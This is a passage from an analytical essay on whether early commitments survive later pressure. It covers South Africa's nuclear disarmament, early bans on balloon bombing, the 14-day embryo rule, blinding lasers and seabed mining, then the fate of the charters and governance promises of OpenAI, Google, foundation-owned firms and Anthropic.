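The threat also faded before the programme stopped. For most of 1989 Armscor was still equipping new laboratories, and it planned to replace the existing bombs with upgraded ones by 2000. The order to stop came only after a new president took office.

South Africa's wish to end its isolation helps explain what changed. De Klerk wanted to dismantle apartheid and bring the country back into the world economy, and he called the bombs an obstacle to better foreign relations. The rewards came quickly. South Africa resumed its seat at the IAEA's General Conference in September 1991, after twelve years away, and the United States lifted its nuclear sanctions.

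But those rewards had not been on offer before. Stumpf writes that earlier governments saw no point in joining the NPT without political reform, because other countries would have gone on shunning South Africa over apartheid. Pauly (2025), who uses South Africa as one of four main cases in *The Art of Coercion*, describes this as a general weakness of threats. A government facing several demands has little reason to give way on one if it expects the punishment to continue because of the others.

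Stumpf goes further and argues that American sanctions helped push South Africa towards the bomb. He says the United States lost what little influence it had when it cut off reactor fuel in 1976. But South Africa had approved a nuclear explosive two years before the cut-off, and Stumpf is hardly neutral, since he ran an organisation that the sanctions had hurt. The Institute for Science and International Security takes the more balanced view that isolation can increase a country's incentive to build weapons while sanctions slow its progress.

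Domestic politics mattered mainly through who was in charge. Liberman found some support for the idea that the nuclear establishment drove the programme, because secrecy shielded it from critics. But politicians made the decisive choices to build the bombs and to scrap them. Secrecy may even have made scrapping them easier. Stumpf, quoted in the Wisconsin Project's *South Africa's Nuclear Autopsy*, said that fewer than five or ten people oversaw the whole programme, so there was no public lobby for keeping weapons that the public didn't know about.

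The most awkward explanation is that white leaders didn't want a black government to inherit the bomb. The National Interest's *Why South Africa Built Nuclear Weapons and Gave Up Nuclear Weapons* reports that de Klerk denies this, but casts doubt on whether all his security officials felt the same way. Harris lists this motive among the unanswered questions in *South Africa Nuclear Weapons and Secrecy*.

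The enrichment plant closed the day before de Klerk legalised the ANC, which suggests that he may have disarmed to keep the bomb from an ANC government. Destroying the blueprints fits that motive, but a government worried about terrorists or foreign buyers would have destroyed them too, and IAEA inspectors urged South Africa to destroy the sensitive drawings that were left. However, de Klerk kept the uranium, the hardest material to make, which he would hardly have done if his main aim had been to stop the ANC from building a bomb. He told parliament that it would go towards producing medical isotopes.

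Fear of an ANC bomb may have hastened the decision, but there is little direct evidence that it did. There is much better evidence that South Africa disarmed because the threat had ended and it wanted to end its isolation. These two reasons are hard to separate because both made the bomb less useful in the same two years.

### What has lasted

South Africa's restraint has lasted more than three decades. A 1993 law made it a crime for any South African to help develop nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Nelson Mandela's cabinet adopted its own non-proliferation policy in August 1994, four months after the first democratic election. Negotiators finished drafting the treaty for the African nuclear-weapon-free zone in June 1995 at Pelindaba, where scientists had made South Africa's first bomb.

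Later South African governments accepted more than the NPT requires. South Africa adopted the Additional Protocol in 2002 (Heinonen 2014, *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*), while Brazil and Argentina still refuse it. In 2019, South Africa also ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons outright (NTI, *Arsenal and Missile Types*).

South Africa has been much less willing to give up the uranium from its bombs. The Center for Public Integrity, an American news organisation, reported in 2015 that President Barack Obama had written to President Jacob Zuma in 2011, proposing that South Africa turn the remaining 220 kg or so into reactor fuel with American help. Zuma declined. South Africa correctly holds that the NPT lets it keep such material for peaceful purposes under inspection. But de Klerk's original reason for keeping it has weakened, since the country's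 research reactor switched to low-enriched fuel in 2009.

South Africa kept 220 kg of uranium, enough for four bombs of the old design at 55 kg each, and so retained a significant latent capability. Inspectors would probably notice if it removed the uranium, but they might not have long to act, because the first South African bomb was fairly simple and acquiring the uranium had been the slowest part of making it.

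### Did de Klerk bind Mandela?

De Klerk left Mandela's government no bombs or blueprints. He also left it bound by a treaty that required three months' notice to leave and a law that a new parliament could repeal. Mandela's government could have started again if it had been willing to accept the consequences, because it still had the uranium and the country had many engineers who had done the work before.

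The ANC never tried to reverse South Africa's disarmament because it never wanted to. It had condemned the bomb as a tool of apartheid and pressed for more disclosure than de Klerk first offered. Its good record is therefore weak evidence that de Klerk constrained it, just as compliance with a treaty proves little when only willing countries sign. No South African government since 1994 has faced a threat that a nuclear weapon would obviously help with, so the promise remains untested.

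De Klerk's measures would still have mattered if the ANC had been divided. Supporters of a bomb would have had to argue openly for breaking a treaty and giving up the trade that South Africa had just regained. Keeping an existing arsenal would have been much easier, because nobody would have had to decide anything. Disarming first meant that South Africa would stay without nuclear weapons if the next government did nothing, and that probably restrained the government more than any legal promise did.

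An earlier South African promise shows how little a signature alone can bind a later government. Vorster's government ratified the international ban on biological weapons in 1975. In the 1980s, under his successor P. W. Botha, South Africa developed such weapons anyway and purportedly used them (Heinonen, 2016, *Lessons learned from dismantlement of South Africa's biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons*). Botha led the same party as Vorster, but he thought the weapons would be useful, and the treaty provided no inspectors to catch him.

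## Did limits on immature technologies last once the technologies worked?

South Africa gave up weapons it had already built. In four other cases, governments or scientists limited a technology before it worked well, and it then improved. These cases test early commitment better than most of the nuclear ones, though none is a perfect test. For example, armies had prototype blinding lasers by 1995, and a mining consortium had lifted ore from the Pacific floor before governments agreed on seabed rules in 1982.

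| Limit | Agreed | Became practical | Strong reason to break it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bombing from balloons | 1899, for five years | About 1907 to 1911 | By 1914 | Lapsed in 1905; most great powers refused the renewal |
| No growing human embryos past 14 days | Proposed in 1979 and 1984; British law in 1990 | From 2016 | From 2016 | Scientific guideline relaxed in 2021; British law unchanged |
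| No lasers designed to blind | 1995 | Prototypes by 1995 | Never clearly | In force, with no established violation |
| No deep-seabed mining outside a UN system | 1982, revised in 1994 | Trials in 1978 and 2022 | From about 2021 | In force for members; the United States has its own permit system |

### Bombs from balloons

At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, governments agreed to a five-year ban on launching explosives "from balloons, or by other new methods of a similar nature" (International Committee of the Red Cross, *Declaration (IV,1), to Prohibit, for the Term of Five Years, the Launching*). They were giving up very little. When Austria floated explosive balloons towards Venice in 1849, some blew back and exploded over the Austrian army. *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026), from the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war centre, describes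 this incident and explains why the ban was so short.

William Crozier, an American captain at the 1899 Hague conference, thought balloons were so hard to aim from that their bombs would probably hit bystanders without helping the army that dropped them. But he expected balloons to improve, so he proposed banning their use for bombing for only five years. Historians disagree about whether he had first wanted a permanent ban. With the time limit, governments lost the main advantage of committing early, because they would have to decide again once they knew more about what aircraft could do.

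The Hague ban on bombing from the air expired on 4 September 1905, before anyone could do it effectively, so it was never tested. By the second Hague conference, in 1907, engineers had built steerable airships and aeroplanes were improving fast. France, the leading air power, opposed renewing the ban. Germany, which had a significant fleet of airships, and Russia, which was quickly building one, did not sign the renewal.

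France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia had all ratified the first ban, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*, but none of them is listed as a member in the database's *Declaration prohibiting the discharge of projectiles and explosives from balloons* (1907), which renewed it. Britain stayed out in 1899 but joined the 1907 renewal because it had almost no military aircraft and feared being bombed. Of the 44 states at the conference, 27 signed the renewal. When war broke out in 1914, 17 states were bound by it, and Britain and the United States were the only great powers among them.

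Even those 17 had no obligation in a general war, because the declaration applied only between members and no longer bound any of them once a single non-member joined either side. This was a sensible precaution, since no government wants to hold back while its enemy's ally drops bombs.

In 1912, newspapers reported that an Italian airship had bombed a town near Tripoli and killed four noncombatants. *The Use of Balloons in the War Between Italy and Turkey*, an editorial in an American law journal, pointed out that the 1907 renewal of the Hague declaration against bombing from the air bound neither country, because Turkey had signed it and Italy had not. *Proposed Rules for the Regulation of Aerial Warfare* (Garner, 1924) concluded that the declaration bound none of the countries fighting in the First World War. By February 1918, the British government had counted 1,284 noncombatants killed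 in England by German air raids.

The 1907 conference did produce a weaker rule. France proposed adding the words "by any means whatsoever" to an existing ban on bombarding undefended towns. Air powers could accept this because it limited their targets but let them keep their aircraft. The rule's legal force in the First World War was doubtful, since Italy, Serbia, Turkey and other belligerents had not ratified the convention that contained it.

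The renewed ban still exists because it was to last until the end of a third peace conference, which the war prevented and nobody held later. In 1942 the US War Department announced that the declaration "is not binding and will not be observed", but the United States never formally withdrew. China is also a party, so the ban could in theory apply to a war between only those two countries.

For decades this hardly mattered, because attack balloons were of little use. No country left the ban for a century. But in 2025, Ukraine used cheap balloons with satellite positioning to attack Russian oil refineries. In the Lieber Institute article, Colonel Ted Richard, an American military lawyer, now recommends that the United States withdraw from the ban so that it can use such weapons freely.

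### Human embryos and the fourteenth day

In 1979, a year after the birth of the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation, an ethics board advising the US government proposed that researchers keep human embryos alive in the laboratory for no more than 14 days. A British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended the same limit in 1984. In 1990 Parliament barred researchers from keeping embryos beyond 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever comes first. The streak is a faint line that marks where the body's axis will form, and it appears at about the stage when an embryo can no longer split into twins.

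Warnock also had a practical reason for choosing a number. "Everyone can count up to 14," she said, according to BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*. The rule barely restricted scientists at the time, because they could rarely keep embryos alive for more than a few days. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, University of Oslo ethicist Anna Smajdor wonders whether the rule was ever a moral constraint or only a way to reassure the public that some things were off limits.

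In 2016, teams at the University of Cambridge and Rockefeller University in New York reported growing human embryos for 12 or 13 days, and both stopped because of the 14-day limit. The Cambridge scientists would have committed a crime by going past it. The Rockefeller scientists faced only guidelines, not a federal law, including those of the International Society for Stem Cell Research, the field's main professional body. The limit therefore held the first time scientists came close to breaking it, even where it had no legal force.

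The society's ban on growing embryos past 14 days did not last long. In May 2021 the society took this work off its list of forbidden research. It set no new limit, but it called for public discussion and said that specialist committees could consider individual proposals where the law and public opinion allowed them.

A sceptic would say that scientists kept the rule while it didn't restrict their work and rewrote it five years after it began to. The society's defenders can reply that the facts had changed, since in 1984 nobody could grow a three-week-old embryo in a dish, let alone learn anything from one. If the original limit weighed the benefits of research against its moral harm, larger benefits are a reason to reconsider it. Both points seem right. The revision may have been justified, but the guideline still failed to bind the profession that wrote it.

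British law has lasted longer. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body that studies ethical questions in medicine, notes that laboratories now destroy embryos at 14 days because the law requires it, not because they lack the technique to grow them longer. This is unusually direct evidence that an early limit restrains people, since researchers openly want to go further.

The pressure to change the law is growing. In 2024 the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which regulates this research, recommended a 28-day limit, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. In December 2026 the Nuffield Council recommended 30 days, after consulting a citizens' summit of 110 people. Supporters say a longer limit would let researchers study the stages when organs begin to form and some congenital conditions arise. Smajdor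 answers that the public hears about these benefits from the scientists who would gain most from the change, and that scientists made exaggerated promises about embryonic stem cells.

Neither body can change the limit, and Parliament last amended the Act in 2008. In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, a peer who had served on the HFEA called the government's response "disappointing" and asked for a draft bill (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The regulator's briefing for that debate, the HFEA's *House of Lords debate* (2026), proposed reforms to patient safety, online services and penalties but none to the 14-day limit. The limit stays in force unless Parliament votes to change it, so it has survived partly because parliamentary time is scarce.

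Researchers may also find a way around the limit, because they can now use stem cells to build models of early embryos. These models fall outside the existing British rules, but a voluntary code has covered the work since 2024. The Nuffield Council wants the law to treat the models separately from embryos, and warns that Australia effectively halted such research by treating them alike. Good models could weaken the case for growing real embryos longer, or they could legally raise most of the concerns that Warnock's committee had about embryos.

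### Lasers designed to blind

By 1995 several armies had worked on lasers that could permanently blind soldiers. Norinco, a Chinese state arms company, was advertising one called the ZM-87, which it said could injure eyes more than two kilometres away. The US Army was preparing to buy a rifle-mounted laser, the Laser Countermeasure System, to find and disable enemy gun sights and other optics. This laser could also have blinded anyone looking through them.

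Sweden and Switzerland had raised the issue of blinding lasers in 1986, and the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch later campaigned for a ban. They argued that blinding someone for life was needlessly cruel, and that small lasers could spread quickly. The Pentagon resisted at first, but in September 1995 it renounced lasers designed to blind people permanently, and in October it cancelled the rifle-mounted system. That same month, governments meeting in Vienna adopted a protocol banning such weapons, which took effect in 1998. China reportedly stopped making the ZM-87 in about 2000.

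The protocol bans countries from using or transferring lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, but not from developing or keeping them. It also doesn't cover blindness that results incidentally from a lawful use of lasers, including an attack on optical equipment. Armies therefore kept their rangefinders, their target designators and the dazzlers that blind people temporarily. They have since added anti-drone lasers that could easily destroy an eye.

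Nobody has established a violation of the protocol on blinding laser weapons. In 2018 the United States complained that Chinese lasers near Djibouti had caused minor eye injuries to two airmen, which China denied. In 2023 the Philippines said that a Chinese coast guard ship had temporarily blinded some of its sailors with a laser. Neither injury was permanent, and an accuser would also have to show that the laser was designed to blind people permanently. The protocol has no inspectors to check this. The absence of proven violations is encouraging, but the record would probably look much the same if a few countries had blinding lasers in storage.

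It is also unclear how much anyone wanted to break the protocol. Soldiers can already stop an enemy with a rifle, and dazzlers are lawful. This weakens the protocol as a precedent for limits on autonomous weapons, which armies value far more. But the US Army wanted its rifle-mounted laser enough to prepare to buy it, and the campaign helped stop the weapon before soldiers trained with it or factories depended on it. That timing probably mattered, even though prototypes already existed.

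### Mining the deep seabed

Potato-sized lumps of rock containing nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese cover parts of the Pacific floor, four to six kilometres down. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea calls the seabed beyond national waters "the common heritage of mankind". It allows mining there, but countries and companies can acquire rights to the minerals only through an international body, the International Seabed Authority.

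A consortium had raised about 800 tonnes of these nodules in a trial in 1978, and many governments expected commercial mining to follow soon and bargained on that basis. The United States refused to sign, objecting to limits on production and to a rule that would have made companies share mining technology with the Authority's own mining enterprise and with developing countries. Metal prices then fell, and the industry lost interest for decades.

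By the early 1990s, nearly all the countries that had ratified the convention were developing ones with no means of mining the deep sea. Governments rewrote the mining rules in 1994 to bring in the industrial countries. They dropped compulsory technology transfer, the production limits, and a $1 million annual fee that miners would have owed before producing anything. They also offered the largest economy a guaranteed seat on the Authority's council. Most industrial countries then joined, but the US Senate never approved the convention.

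The revision weakened the commitment before countries had an incentive to break it. But without the revision, the regime might have bound only countries that couldn't mine, much as the Treaty of Tlatelolco in its first decades bound only countries that couldn't build nuclear weapons. The central rule, that nobody may mine without the Authority's approval, survived, and the regime gained the members it most needed.

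The 1994 agreement also lets a member whose company intends to mine ask the Authority to finish its mining regulations within two years. If the Authority misses this deadline, its council must still consider the company's application. Nauru, a small Pacific state that sponsors a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company, used this clause in 2021. The following year the company raised about 3,000 tonnes of nodules in a trial. The deadline passed in July 2023 without regulations, and at the end of 2025 the members still had not agreed on any. By then about 40 countries wanted a pause or a ban.

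In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under a 1980 American law that allows companies to mine the international seabed. Within days, The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied for one. In January 2026 the US ocean agency, NOAA, adopted a rule that lets companies apply for exploration and commercial mining together.

The United States never committed itself to the Authority's rules, and it regards seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas, like fishing. The Authority and many of its members, including China, reply that the common-heritage rule now binds every country. Whoever is right, a company that dislikes the Authority's delays can now turn to a government outside the system.

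Mining without the International Seabed Authority's approval carries risks for The Metals Company. Its other subsidiaries hold exploration contracts from the Authority, which began examining in 2025 whether its contractors were complying with their obligations. Partners and metal processors in member countries may also hesitate to handle nodules that their own governments consider unlawful. These risks may not outweigh the appeal of a large deposit of battery metals and the support of the US government.

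### Guidelines, expiring treaties and statutes

The most useful difference between these limits is what happens when nobody acts. The first balloon ban expired unless governments renewed it, so France could free itself by not signing the renewal. The British embryo limit continues unless Parliament changes it. A scientific society can revise its guideline without a legislature's approval, so the guideline is easy to correct or abandon.

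An expiry date can be justified. Crozier's five-year limit may have won signatures from governments that would have refused a permanent ban. A permanent ban might not have kept France in, since the 1899 text let any member leave on a year's notice, but to leave, France would have had to announce that it wanted to bomb from the air. The blinding laser protocol also requires a year's notice, but it is harder to leave because a member at war when the year ends remains bound until the fighting stops.

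Legal form can't explain all of the difference, however. British embryologists who obey the law may lose a discovery to a foreign laboratory, while an army that gives up aircraft may lose a war. Britain can also prosecute its own scientists, but no court could have stopped the German air raids. A British embryo law that expired every five years might still be renewed each time, and a permanent ban on bombing might still have collapsed in 1914.

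The four well-known cases count against the idea that an early start is enough to make a limit last. Governments restricted balloons years before they could bomb effectively and blinding lasers only after companies had begun to advertise them, but only the laser limit held. The cases cannot show how often early limits succeed, because historians are more likely to remember a ban that failed dramatically or became a model for campaigners than one that did neither.

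## What happened to company charters once the companies succeeded?

Founders often write a company's strictest promises before it has anything to sell. OpenAI had no products when it promised to put humanity ahead of investors, and by May 2026 it was worth $852 billion, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Few companies' early commitments have come under so much financial pressure. OpenAI has formally kept some of its commitments and dropped others.

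### What OpenAI promised before it had a product

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its founders announced that it would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and its certificate of incorporation ruled out private gain. The founders gave up little by making these commitments, since there were no profits for anyone to take.

In 2018 OpenAI published a charter about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It feared that developers would race to finish first and neglect safety. OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any rival project that shared its values, cared about safety and came close to building AGI first. It would work out the details case by case, but the typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would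 succeed within two years.

In its charter, OpenAI also warned that it would need "substantial resources". In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm, controlled by the nonprofit, to raise them, and capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. A $10 million investment could therefore return at most $1 billion. If it would otherwise have returned $3 billion, the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion. The cap would not affect returns below $1 billion.

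Like the windfall clause in the first section, the cap would cost investors money only if the company succeeded on a scale almost nobody expected. OpenAI also regarded the cap as a safety measure, explaining in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023) that it removed the incentive to "capture value without bound" and risk releasing something catastrophically dangerous. ChatGPT had come out three months earlier, and the incentive to defect was already growing fast.

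### The board's power in November 2023

In November 2023, the nonprofit's directors used their legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor. Many of them had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and two of the directors who had fired him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats.

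During those five days the directors also asked Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, about a merger, but Anthropic declined. This is probably the closest OpenAI has come to joining forces with a competitor, and the directors tried it because the board was in trouble, not because anyone had invoked the charter.

The episode shows that the directors' legal authority gave them little power when they needed employees and investors who could go elsewhere. The charter gave nobody outside the company a reason to take the board's side. The episode doesn't show that the directors were right to fire Altman, since they never fully explained their reasons.

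### How OpenAI removed the cap

In 2024 OpenAI planned a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened. On 28 October 2025 it completed a different version, which turned the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control, but the restructuring removed the cap on returns.

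The foundation received about 26% of the new company and Microsoft about 27%, while employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. At that day's valuation of about $500 billion, the foundation's share was worth roughly $130 billion. The foundation will also get more shares if OpenAI's value grows more than tenfold within 15 years.

Whether this was a good exchange for the foundation depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. If the company had stayed at $500 billion, most investors would never have reached their caps, so a 26% stake may have been worth more to the foundation than its old rights. The comparison changes if OpenAI builds AGI, the outcome for which it designed the caps. The newsletter Obsolete used estimates by the economist Anton Korinek to value the company at $30.9 trillion in that case. Under the old caps, Microsoft would have received less than 1% of this, and the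 foundation would have received the overwhelming majority. With the new shareholdings, and ignoring later share issues and the foundation's possible bonus, Microsoft would have about $8.3 trillion and the foundation about $8 trillion.

Altman said the cap had made sense when a single company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. Obsolete replies that the cap would matter only after enormous success, so removing it would be worthwhile only if investors now thought such success possible. Both can be true. Competition makes extreme profits less likely, but it also means that a company with a cap has to compete for investment with rivals that have none.

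OpenAI told California's attorney general that many potential investors had turned it down because of its nonprofit governance. Investors had also made billions of dollars in funding conditional on the restructuring, so by 2025 keeping the old promises would have put that money at risk. Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, doubted that the cap on investors' returns was much of an obstacle, because someone who bought in at a valuation of $300 billion could have made 100 times their money only if OpenAI reached $30 trillion. But OpenAI had said in 2019 that later investors would probably have lower caps, which weakens his point.

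The cap failed the test in the first section. OpenAI rewrote it lawfully and with all the consent it needed, but the promise still did not hold once breaking it became valuable.

### Who could have stopped the conversion?

The nonprofit's own board, Microsoft, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California could each have blocked the conversion. The board proposed it, and Microsoft agreed in return for its stake and new terms. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing, but that OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

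That left the attorneys general as the only parties with a veto and no financial interest in the result. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", as the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) puts it. Neither official sued, but they obtained several conditions:

- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
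- On safety and security, directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee that belongs to the foundation can halt the release of a model, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, may not sit on the company's board.

These conditions are more specific than anything in the 2018 charter, and a court can enforce some of them. In the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), both sides agreed to take disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither can end the agreement alone. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a weakening of the foundation's special shares. The notice gives the state time to object or sue, but not an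 automatic veto.

The weak point is the overlap between the two organisations' boards, which were identical except for Kolter when the deal closed. The foundation's directors were therefore mostly supervising themselves. Delaware required that, within a year, at least two directors serve only on the foundation's board. The foundation's board may also choose to give up the foundation's special shares, which would end its control.

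Obsolete found that legal experts thought OpenAI should have had to prove that the conversion would advance its mission. Obsolete came to see the decision as political, since both attorneys general are elected and OpenAI had become very powerful, with many lobbyists closely tied to California politics. According to The Wall Street Journal, executives had discussed leaving the state if it blocked the plan, although Altman said he had told California's attorney general that OpenAI would not threaten to leave. Whatever persuaded the officials, they preserved the nonprofit's control but allowed OpenAI to remove the profit cap.

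### Which of the old promises still stand?

OpenAI has often reworded the mission statement in its nonprofit's tax filings. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that the word "safely" eventually disappeared. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, found that the 2024 version had shrunk to one sentence, which says OpenAI aims to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. These changes are revealing, but they matter less than they may seem because the nonprofit's legal mission is in its certificate of incorporation. The California agreement carried that text over to the new company.

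In April 2026, Altman (2026) set out five principles for OpenAI in *Our principles* and left out the promise to assist a rival. He wrote only that OpenAI expects to need periods of collaboration with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, Desmarais (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer competitor.

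But the promise was still in the charter on OpenAI's website in June 2026, and the agreements with both states refer to the charter as the source of the principles the company will use. What would happen if OpenAI deleted the promise is less clear. The California agreement requires the company to publish the charter but does not list changes to it among the events that require 21 days' notice. The state could argue that OpenAI must keep the October 2025 version, and the company could argue that it need only publish the current one.

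OpenAI may never need to delete its promise to assist a rival, because it decides whether the promise applies and can ignore it without changing the text. OpenAI would have to judge that the rival shared its values, took safety seriously and was closer to AGI than OpenAI was. A company in a close race can nearly always find grounds to deny at least one of these. By contrast, investors could have checked the cap on returns with simple arithmetic, and OpenAI had to remove the cap to escape it.

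| Promise | Made | Position in 2026 | Who could block a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit control | 2015 | Kept, with a for-profit company underneath | The nonprofit's board; the attorneys general, through the courts |
| Stop competing and assist a safer rival | 2018 | Still published, but missing from the 2026 principles | Mainly OpenAI itself |
| Cap on investors' returns | 2019 | Removed in 2025 | The nonprofit's board, Microsoft and the two attorneys general |

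### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, left the board in 2018 and sued in 2024. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves unjustly. He wanted a court to undo the for-profit structure and redirect $150 billion to charity.

After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, a nine-person jury took two hours on 18 May 2026 to reject Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI, finding that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims as untimely, along with a related claim against Microsoft. Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury did not rule on the merits, so the verdict does not settle whether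 OpenAI had promised to remain a nonprofit or broke such a promise. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, though the judge thought there was substantial evidence for the jury's finding.

OpenAI argued in its defence that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, that Musk knew this, and that he sued because he couldn't get control of the company. It has also long maintained that its mission requires more capital than donors would give. OpenAI anticipated the need for money in its 2018 charter, which supports this claim. But the charter doesn't support removing the profit cap, which OpenAI created a year later to raise money without giving investors unlimited profits.

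The deadline is a problem for anyone who relies on an early commitment. OpenAI moved away from its original form in stages over ten years, and the early stages looked modest. A donor who sues at the first change may have little harm to show, but a donor who waits for the full effect may miss the deadline. Public officials can watch for gradual change better than donors can, if someone is required to notify them of it.

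### Google's promise about weapons

Google has dropped the promise "Don't Be Evil", a motto it included in its prospectus when it went public in 2004. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that the motto was not legally binding.

In June 2018 Google made a more precise commitment. Thousands of employees had protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract in which Google's AI analysed drone footage. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, responded with principles that listed uses of AI Google would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violated international norms. Google could already do some of the work it was renouncing, so this was not an early commitment.

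The promise seems to have had some effect. Google let the Maven contract lapse, and in October 2018 it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, but also that it lacked some of the required security certifications, so the principles may not fully explain the withdrawal.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, wrote in a blog post explaining the change that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law, but does not rule out weapons.

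Even if that argument is right, Google could act on it easily, without a vote or the approval of a regulator or court. The main deterrent to breaking the promise had been staff anger, which had become less of a threat. In 2024 Google fired about 50 employees after protests over a contract with the Israeli government. Promises that companies make to calm their employees will probably last about as long as those employees have bargaining power.

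### Companies that foundations own

Some corporate charters have lasted much longer. In 1889 the physicist Ernst Abbe, a partner in the German optics firm Carl Zeiss, set up the Carl Zeiss Foundation, and in 1891 he gave it his share of the business. The foundation still owns the whole firm. Zeiss and its sister company, the glassmaker Schott, became stock corporations in 2004, but the foundation's statute forbids it to sell their shares.

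Abbe gave up an asset that was already valuable, so he didn't commit early either. The charter has lasted partly because he left no one who could profit from undoing it. The foundation has no shareholders, and its managers cannot sell the company and keep the proceeds. OpenAI's nonprofit also had no shareholders, but the for-profit arm beneath it had investors and employees who stood to gain a great deal if the cap ended.

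Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has studied many similar companies in Denmark, where foundations control the brewer Carlsberg and the drugmaker Novo Nordisk. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), he and three colleagues found that such companies change owners and managers less often, borrow less and survive longer than others. About 60% of them survive for 40 years, compared with about 10% of other companies, according to a figure often quoted from this research.

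Some of that gap is probably a selection effect. A founder is more likely to leave a healthy company to a foundation than a failing one, and a company that starts out healthy is more likely to last 40 years. Even so, the data count against the idea that a company cannot prosper for long without owners who want as much profit as possible.

They also help explain what was different about OpenAI. A company that borrows little and grows from its own profits seldom has to renegotiate its charter with outside funders. Carlsberg's foundation loosened its charter when the company wanted to make an acquisition it could not otherwise afford. The charter had required the foundation to own more than half of the shares. In 2007 the foundation changed it so that it could keep a majority of the votes with as little as a quarter of the capital. Carlsberg then issued new shares to help buy a British brewer,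 and the foundation kept control.

The fact that these charters lasted also doesn't show that they restrain what companies make. Zeiss supplied military optics in both world wars, and the foundation owned it throughout. Abbe's statute protected the firm's independence and its workers, but he did not try to stop it from selling to armies.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 with an arrangement that borrows from both traditions. It is a public benefit corporation, and its stated purpose, to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, gives its directors a lot of discretion. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". Under Delaware law, shareholders with a large enough stake can sue if directors fail to weigh the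 public benefit, but the public cannot.

Anthropic therefore relies more on who chooses the directors. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust that elects four of the seven directors and whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The seven co-founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the other three directors.

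| Holder | Share of general votes | Directors | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects four | None |
| Founders' special share | 50.1% | Decides three | None |
| Ordinary shares | 49.9% | Can be outvoted on the same three | Yes |
| Non-voting shares, including those of Amazon and Google | None | None | Yes |

Public shareholders therefore cannot force Anthropic to put profit first, even if they all want to. The founders still have a large financial interest, because they also own ordinary shares. In *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) puts their holdings at about 240 million shares each, which were worth about $21 billion at the 20 November closing price of $88.91. Each has pledged to give away 80%, which would leave about $4 billion.

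The founders of Anthropic lose their special share, and the control it gives them, if for 90 days fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds it. If most of them can't agree on how to vote, the share is voted in the same proportions as the public's shares. After the special share disappears, Anthropic will elect its directors in three groups for three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Electing directors in groups makes it harder to take over the board quickly.

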